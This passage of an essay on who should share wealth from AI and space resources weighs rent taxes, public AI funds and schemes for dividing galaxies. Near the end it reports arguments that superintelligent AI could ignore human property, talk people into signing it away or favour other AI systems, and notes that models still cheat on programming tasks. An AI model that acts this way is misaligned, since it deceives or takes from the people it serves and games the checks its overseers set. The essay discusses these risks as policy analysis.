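Computing power is further from George's case because people manufacture it. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000 because factories cannot keep up with demand. The extra $20,000 attracts other manufacturers, and the price falls towards the cost of production. The price stays high only if a firm controls a step that others cannot copy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that high profits may also be the return on a risky investment made years earlier. A government that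 taxed such profits as rent would discourage future investment.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are like free land in the market for AI models. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If a closed model does work worth 100 and the best open one does work worth 90 on the same hardware, the owner of the closed model can charge at most 10 more. Owners of closed models should therefore earn little rent as long as somebody keeps releasing good models for free, though they could earn more if progress becomes so fast that a four-month lead makes an enormous difference.

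If competition keeps down the profits on chips and models, many of the gains from automation may go to landowners. George thought technology in general had this effect, with rents rising as an economy advances while wages stay close to what workers need to survive. On that view, the clerk has a better claim against the owners of well-located land than against the firm whose software replaced her, and a tax on AI firms would miss much of those gains.

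### From natural resources to AI wealth

Left-libertarians would share natural resource rents among everyone. Since nobody made the land, they argue, nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else, and whoever holds more than an equal share should compensate those who hold less. The philosopher Hillel Steiner defends a worldwide version. Forrester, who rejects it, compares it to giving every person one share, which they may not sell, in a company that owns the earth. He estimates natural resource rents at about 8 percent of world output, or $1,040 a year for each person.

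Equal shares of AI wealth are much harder to justify than equal shares of natural resources, because people made the models. Most left-libertarians infer from self-ownership that people may keep much of what their work adds. If an AI firm earns $100 billion, of which $5 billion is rent on land and minerals, the argument for equal shares covers only the $5 billion.

One could treat human knowledge as a natural resource, since no living person made most of it, but a firm that trains a model on Newton's works leaves them just as available to everyone else. By George's law, text that anyone can copy for free earns no rent, while a dataset that nobody else can obtain does. Korinek and Lockwood list such datasets, along with land and radio spectrum, as things governments could tax without discouraging production.

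If the claim rests instead on the work of living people, it does not support equal shares. Forrester supposes that land in Manhattan earns $100 billion a year in rent. An equal division would give $12.50 to everyone on earth, including a subsistence farmer whose community has chosen not to deal with the outside world. Forrester thinks this farmer would be living off the work of New Yorkers, and wants to pay people in proportion to their contribution to the rent. By the same rule, a prolific author should receive more of the wealth from AI than the clerk, who may have contributed nothing.

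Forrester's own rule, however, conflicts with his starting premise that people are entitled to the value of their work. He counts people who bid for a site and lose as contributors to its rent because their demand raises the price, even though wanting a flat in Manhattan is not work.

### Data rents and taxes

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine, the English-born revolutionary, proposed a way to share land rents. He argued that land had originally belonged to everyone, so its owners owed the rest of mankind a "ground rent". A 10 percent charge on inherited property would fund a payment to each person at 21 and a yearly pension from age 50. Paine did not want to abolish private ownership of land, and he regarded the payments as a right rather than charity.

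A data rent would apply his scheme to AI. Developers would pay for each gigabyte of data they train on. The money would fund an equal basic income, since nobody can work out what one person's data is worth. A firm would owe the rent even if it made no profit, as a shop does to its landlord.

The amount of data is a poor measure of what a firm owes, though. A developer that found a way to train on very little data would pay almost nothing, even if its model replaced many clerks. The data also comes from all over the world, while most of the leading firms are American, so it is unclear which government should collect the rent or whose citizens should receive it.

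Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments can raise revenue when wages, their main tax base, shrink. In the first of their two stages, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of what it produces. Governments should then tax consumption, including AI services people buy for themselves, and return money to everyone in equal payments. Taxing chips or robots at this stage would discourage investment, but taxing pure rent would not, since taxing land, for example, does not reduce the amount of it.

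In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes, so a tax on human consumption raises too little revenue. Governments must then tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to deciding how much to harvest each year from a resource that is still growing.

Suppose the AI systems have capital of 100, which grows to 120 by the end of the year after their spending. A 4 percent tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow. A 20 percent tax gives them 24 but leaves only 96, less than the systems started with. Ten years later, the low tax yields about 20 a year and the high one about 16. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually about 4 percent. If people are less willing to accept a low income now for a higher one later, the best rate rises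 to about 11 percent in one example.

This theory is about how to raise money, and it contains no baseline. The best rate depends on people's patience and would be the same whether the AI systems had made their wealth themselves or taken it from others.

### Public ownership

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would take shares instead of money from AI companies. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. Every year, Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments and on public needs such as health care and housing.

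In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year. That would replace about a fifteenth of what the clerk lost. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, which young companies often don't pay.

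The bill's stated justification is that AI is a "public resource" that gets its value from the collective intelligence of humanity. This has the same weakness as the argument from shared knowledge, and it is hard to reconcile with a fund that pays only Americans. The bill would also give the fund a matching share for every share a company issues later, which would discourage new investment, unlike a tax on land rent. Korinek and Lockwood favour public stakes in AI companies, partly because the stakes would gain value if AI transformed the economy and wages fell. But they consider a surprise tax on existing capital impractical because investors would fear another one.

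A public stake has support well beyond the left. AP reports that Donald Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman have shown interest in one, though Sanders would go much further and give the public a say in how the companies are run.

I think this say in decisions is the best reason for collective ownership. Suppose the owner of all the AI systems pays the clerk $60,000 a year. She is now as well off as she would be under joint ownership, which satisfies every baseline in the table, but he can stop paying whenever he likes. George's islanders have the same problem even if their landlord is kind. An argument from concentrated power does not depend on AI firms having taken anything from anyone, so it avoids the difficult step from natural resources to AI wealth. It also explains why people might want votes in these companies as well as money from them.

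The same argument can count against the Sanders bill. The president would appoint seven commissioners from lists supplied by leaders of Congress, and they would vote half the shares in every large AI company and choose directors for its board. The bill forbids the commissioners to coordinate competing companies. In *An End to AI Competition*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the directors have the same goals. A president who controlled the commission would have more power over AI than any one company has now.

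Giving the shares directly to individuals, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital, would spread that power more widely. But many people would sell because they needed the money, and the votes could soon belong to a few rich buyers. A ban on selling would prevent this, although it would also stop the clerk from selling her shares to replace the $15,000 she lost this year.

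## Space resources: first takers and bargaining over shares

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought estimate that it includes about 10 billion galaxies, more than one for every person alive, each with around 100 billion stars. Nobody owns any of it yet, so it resembles the plentiful land that Locke had in mind. But a single firm, state or AI system might take most of it before anyone else arrives.

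### How the first to expand could take most of it

The race would start inside the Solar System. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If AI systems can run factories that build more factories, whoever first moves this industry into space could soon have far more energy than everyone on Earth. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calculates that a billion-kilogram colony that doubled in size every month could take apart the planet Mercury in about four years. At that rate, a rival who started six months later would stay 64 times smaller for as long as both kept doubling.

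Leaving the Solar System might then take relatively little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that 10 billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy, could reach 99 percent of the speed of light on less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Each probe would carry machinery for building a settlement from local materials. The figure is a minimum for acceleration alone, and a real probe would also have to slow down on arrival. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first division of the stars would last indefinitely. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes the likely default as "seizers keepers", meaning that whichever country or company grabs the resources first keeps them.

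### What space law leaves open

SpaceX now plans a city on the Moon within ten years, which would power factories and launch AI data centres into orbit, according to The Space Review's *We can build cities on the Moon—but who will govern them?*. It is unclear whether the company could own the land. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body and requires them to use space in the interests of all countries. The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* points out that the treaty does not address private property. The institute wants laws that would let permanent settlements claim and resell the land around their bases.

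This gap in the treaty may be smaller than it looks. The treaty also makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their companies in space. A private title has little force unless some government enforces it, and a government that keeps everyone else out of a crater is acting much as if it were sovereign there.

Governments also disagree about mining. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on it, while a United Nations committee is still discussing whether the world needs common rules, as The Space Review reports. Under the Moon Treaty of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined, nobody may own the Moon's surface or its natural resources "in place". O'Brien argues in *Beyond UNISPACE* that the treaty still leaves room for property in what people extract, much as Locke's acorns become property when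 someone gathers them. But a ban on owning resources only while they are in place would hardly limit a taker that could extract a whole planet.

### Locke and Nozick in space

Babie argues in *Beautiful Craterfront Property for Sale!* that a nation that creates private property on the Moon must also explain why the owner's rights should prevail over everyone else's. Locke's explanation fits space better than it fitted America because, as far as anyone knows, nobody lives in space. A settler who takes one star leaves others practically as many as before. But the supply is finite and the nearest stars are the most useful, so someone who claims everything within reach does not leave enough, or as good, for others.

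Locke's spoilage rule also matters again, because it implies that launching a probe towards a galaxy is not enough to own it. Even at 99 percent of the speed of light, probes would take about 30 billion years to reach most of the reachable galaxies, and many of the stars there would burn out unused in the meantime. The rule limits claims made far in advance, but it does not help a settler who arrives second.

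Nozick's condition may allow the leader to take nearly everything, because a person who would never have reached another galaxy loses nothing when someone else does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a leader could come to dominate everyone else without making anyone worse off in absolute terms. The blogger Scott Alexander is more cheerful in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He jokes that even if a few oligarchs capture everything, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Anyone who owned a habitable moon would be far above Nozick's baseline.

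Rivals who are only slightly behind have a better complaint. Nozick's reasoning about the finder of a rare medicine implies that if a rival would have reached Mars two years after the leader, the leader's exclusive claim should last about two years. A permanent claim would be worth far more. But this argument protects only people who would have gone themselves or benefited from someone else going. A farmer in Kenya, for example, would have a complaint only if the runner-up would have used space resources in a way that benefited the farmer.

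### Gauthier's proviso and the bargain

David Gauthier used the proviso for a different purpose in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to accept moral rules, because the rules let them cooperate to everyone's benefit. He treated the rules as the outcome of a bargain. Any bargain depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party would have without an agreement. If one party's disagreement point may include what it could take by force, the other will have to settle for very little.

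Gauthier therefore required the parties to start from holdings that satisfy a version of the Lockean proviso, under which nobody may better their own position by worsening someone else's. He judged whether a person had worsened another's position by comparing it with what it would have been in that person's absence. A passer-by who ignores a drowning man leaves him no worse off than if she had not been there, but someone who pushed him in has worsened his position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that this condition also has a practical purpose, since people are unlikely to keep an agreement that began with coercion.

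To divide the gains, Gauthier proposed a rule called minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. Its relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it then gives up:

relative concession = (largest claim − share received) ÷ (largest claim − disagreement payoff)

The rule picks the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. When two parties divide a fixed total and value every unit equally, each concedes half of its possible gain.

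Suppose a leader and everyone else have 100 units of space resources to divide. If they race, the leader ends up with 60, the others end up with 10, and 30 are destroyed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how rivals could waste resources this way by burning them up to launch more and faster probes, though it is unclear how much they would lose. Neither side would accept less than it would get by racing, so the leader can claim at most 90 and the others at most 40. If they settle on 75 for the leader and 25 for the others, each side gives up 15 of the 30 units it could have gained over racing.

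Now suppose that neither side may seize anything before they agree. Each keeps what it can use without shutting the other out, which is 20 units for the leader and 10 for the others, while 70 lie idle. The leader can now claim at most 90, and the others at most 80. If they settle on 55 for the leader and 45 for the others, each side gives up 35 of the 70 units it could have gained.

| | Racing if talks fail | No seizure if talks fail |
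|---|---|---|
| Leader's disagreement payoff | 60 | 20 |
| Others' disagreement payoff | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from agreeing | 30 | 70 |
| Leader's share | 75 | 55 |
| Others' share | 25 | 45 |

Gauthier later stopped treating morality as a bargain, and in 2013 he proposed maximizing the smallest proportionate gain. That rule produces the same shares in this example. The leader gets its extra 20 units entirely because of what it could have seized.

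However, Gauthier's proviso may not rule out the race. The others have 10 units in both columns. If they would also have had only 10 without the leader, the race has not made them worse off, and the leader may bargain from 60. The proviso forbids the race only if the others would eventually have used some of the idle 70 themselves.

The leader can make the same comparison from its own side, since it could have had all 100 units if the others had never existed. Gauthier allowed people to worsen someone else's position when that was the only way to avoid worsening their own. If each side could use the whole supply alone, any division leaves at least one of them worse off than if the other did not exist. Cohen found the same problem with land.

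### Why the strongest party would agree

Gauthier argues that people should keep the bargain because those who cheat lose the benefits of cooperation. This works only if the parties need each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each party must be able to contribute something or at least threaten to cause trouble, and critics object that this leaves out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. In a race for space, most of humanity could also have nothing to contribute and no way to cause trouble.

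Suppose the leader could seize 95 units, leave 1 for everyone else and lose only 4 in the process. Under Gauthier's rule, a bargain that starts from there gives the leader 97, while one that starts from no seizure still gives it 55. The leader has a self-interested reason to accept 97 but not 55. If it could take all 100 without losing any, cooperation would produce no surplus to bargain over. Gauthier set out to show that wrongdoing is irrational, but he cannot show that in this case, even if taking everything would be wrong.

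The eventual leader has better reasons to agree before anyone knows who will lead. If two equal rivals each have an even chance of getting 60 or 10 from a race, each would get 35 on average, while an equal split would give each 50 for certain. Weaker countries also have more power at this stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if international law clearly prohibited exclusive claims, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

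MacAskill suggests that new space laws include a clause making any claim beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance now, because few officials expect anyone to settle other stars soon. By the time they do, he thinks settlement may be only a few years away.

### Dividing space in advance

The most modest schemes charge people for what they take. The World Economic Forum's *Could space mining benefit everyone?* (2016) proposes an international body that would license space mining, charge a royalty and pay a yearly dividend to every adult on Earth as a part-owner. In *Space Invaders* (2022), the philosopher Rebecca Lowe proposes that people rent plots on the Moon for limited periods. A time limit gives latecomers a chance at a crater that, under a royalty alone, could stay permanently with whoever got there first. But somebody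 must be able to collect the money or evict the tenant. A landlord on Earth could do this on the Moon but not in the Andromeda galaxy, because a signal from Earth would take 2.5 million years to get there.

A more ambitious plan would give everyone a share of the galaxies. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that his colleagues moved the material on galaxy auctions into an epilogue and a supplement because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. According to a commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion on the Alignment Forum, each person receives a ticket, which they may sell, to about a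 ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly one galaxy.

Equal tickets resemble the equal shares of natural resources that left-libertarians want, but the right to sell could undo the equality. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (July 2026) objects that people who happened to be rich when advanced AI arrived would buy up other people's galaxies and keep them forever. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy could buy extra years of life as well as luxuries. The owner of one galaxy might die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. The post compares the plan to Russia after communism, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, so a few owners ended up in control. It proposes banning people from selling, mortgaging or leasing out their share for long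 periods, much as many countries ban the sale of organs.

The comparison with Russia may exaggerate the danger. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. At $50,000 a ticket, half of humanity's tickets would cost about $200 trillion, a large part of the world's present wealth, though the rich may have far more by then. Few people in the scenario would need to sell, because a public dividend pays everyone $1.6 million a year by 2035. Most sellers would probably have no interest in a distant galaxy, and a ban would stop them from trading it for something they want. The better argument for a ban is that the sellers' descendants would inherit the result of a sale they never agreed to.

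Releasing the resources in stages would protect later generations more directly. According to the same post, the supplement to *AI 2040* considers distributing 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on. The post suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first, then holding a new competition or public decision for each further shell of the same thickness. That first region would cover only a small part of our galaxy, so almost everything would remain for later generations. Of all these schemes, this comes closest to leaving "enough, and as good" for them.

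One reader objected that people could win the later rounds by making many copies of themselves. The post's author replied that the rules could count all the copies as one person. Early owners might also become powerful enough to ignore the later rounds, and someone would have to stop settlers from flying past the boundary.

### Whether property would survive superintelligence

All these schemes assume that legal claims will bind whoever has the power to ignore them. Lermen's *On owning galaxies* (2026) rejects this assumption, arguing that property rights depend on somebody's power to enforce them and that superintelligence would overturn the present balance of power. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had more military power and took their gold. An AI system that respected contracts could still persuade people to sign everything away. Several AI systems might respect one another's property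 but not humans'. Even a system that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

Alexander's reply concedes that nobody would get anything from an AI system with the wrong goals. But he thinks companies might succeed in building AI that follows a written specification, serves its users and obeys the law, as they are already trying to do. Governments and markets could then continue much as before, partly because nobody would have time to replace them. A chief executive who secretly wanted the AI to obey him alone would need help from many employees. Alexander points out that OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams criticised its chief executive, Sam Altman, then left and founded competitors.

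Other commenters replied that models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that the models have not fully internalized their specifications. They also pointed out that a whole company might use its AI against everyone else, even if no single executive could.

Alexander defends the survival of property only as one possibility among many, which seems right. Lermen's argument is a good reason not to buy AI shares in the hope of owning a galaxy, but it does not make planning for a fair division pointless. An AI system that cared about people but disregarded their existing titles would still need a principle for deciding who gets what.

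Forethought proposes building enforcement into the settlements. Punishing theft afterwards would not work between galaxies, because news of it could take millions of years to arrive. Every probe would therefore carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Nozick's minimal state, that would remain more powerful than anyone in the settlement. It would stop people from seizing other people's stars, wasting resources in a race or launching a probe without a nightwatchman, but would otherwise let them govern themselves. It might also enforce contracts and collect taxes, which would solve the landlord's problem in Andromeda.

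The proposal has large risks of its own. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one flaw could endanger every settlement, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one failed. A bad rule could also last forever. Forethought would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

A nightwatchman would also protect an unfair first division as reliably as a fair one. Somebody would have to make the leader install it before the first launch, because a probe with a year's head start at 99 percent of the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch.
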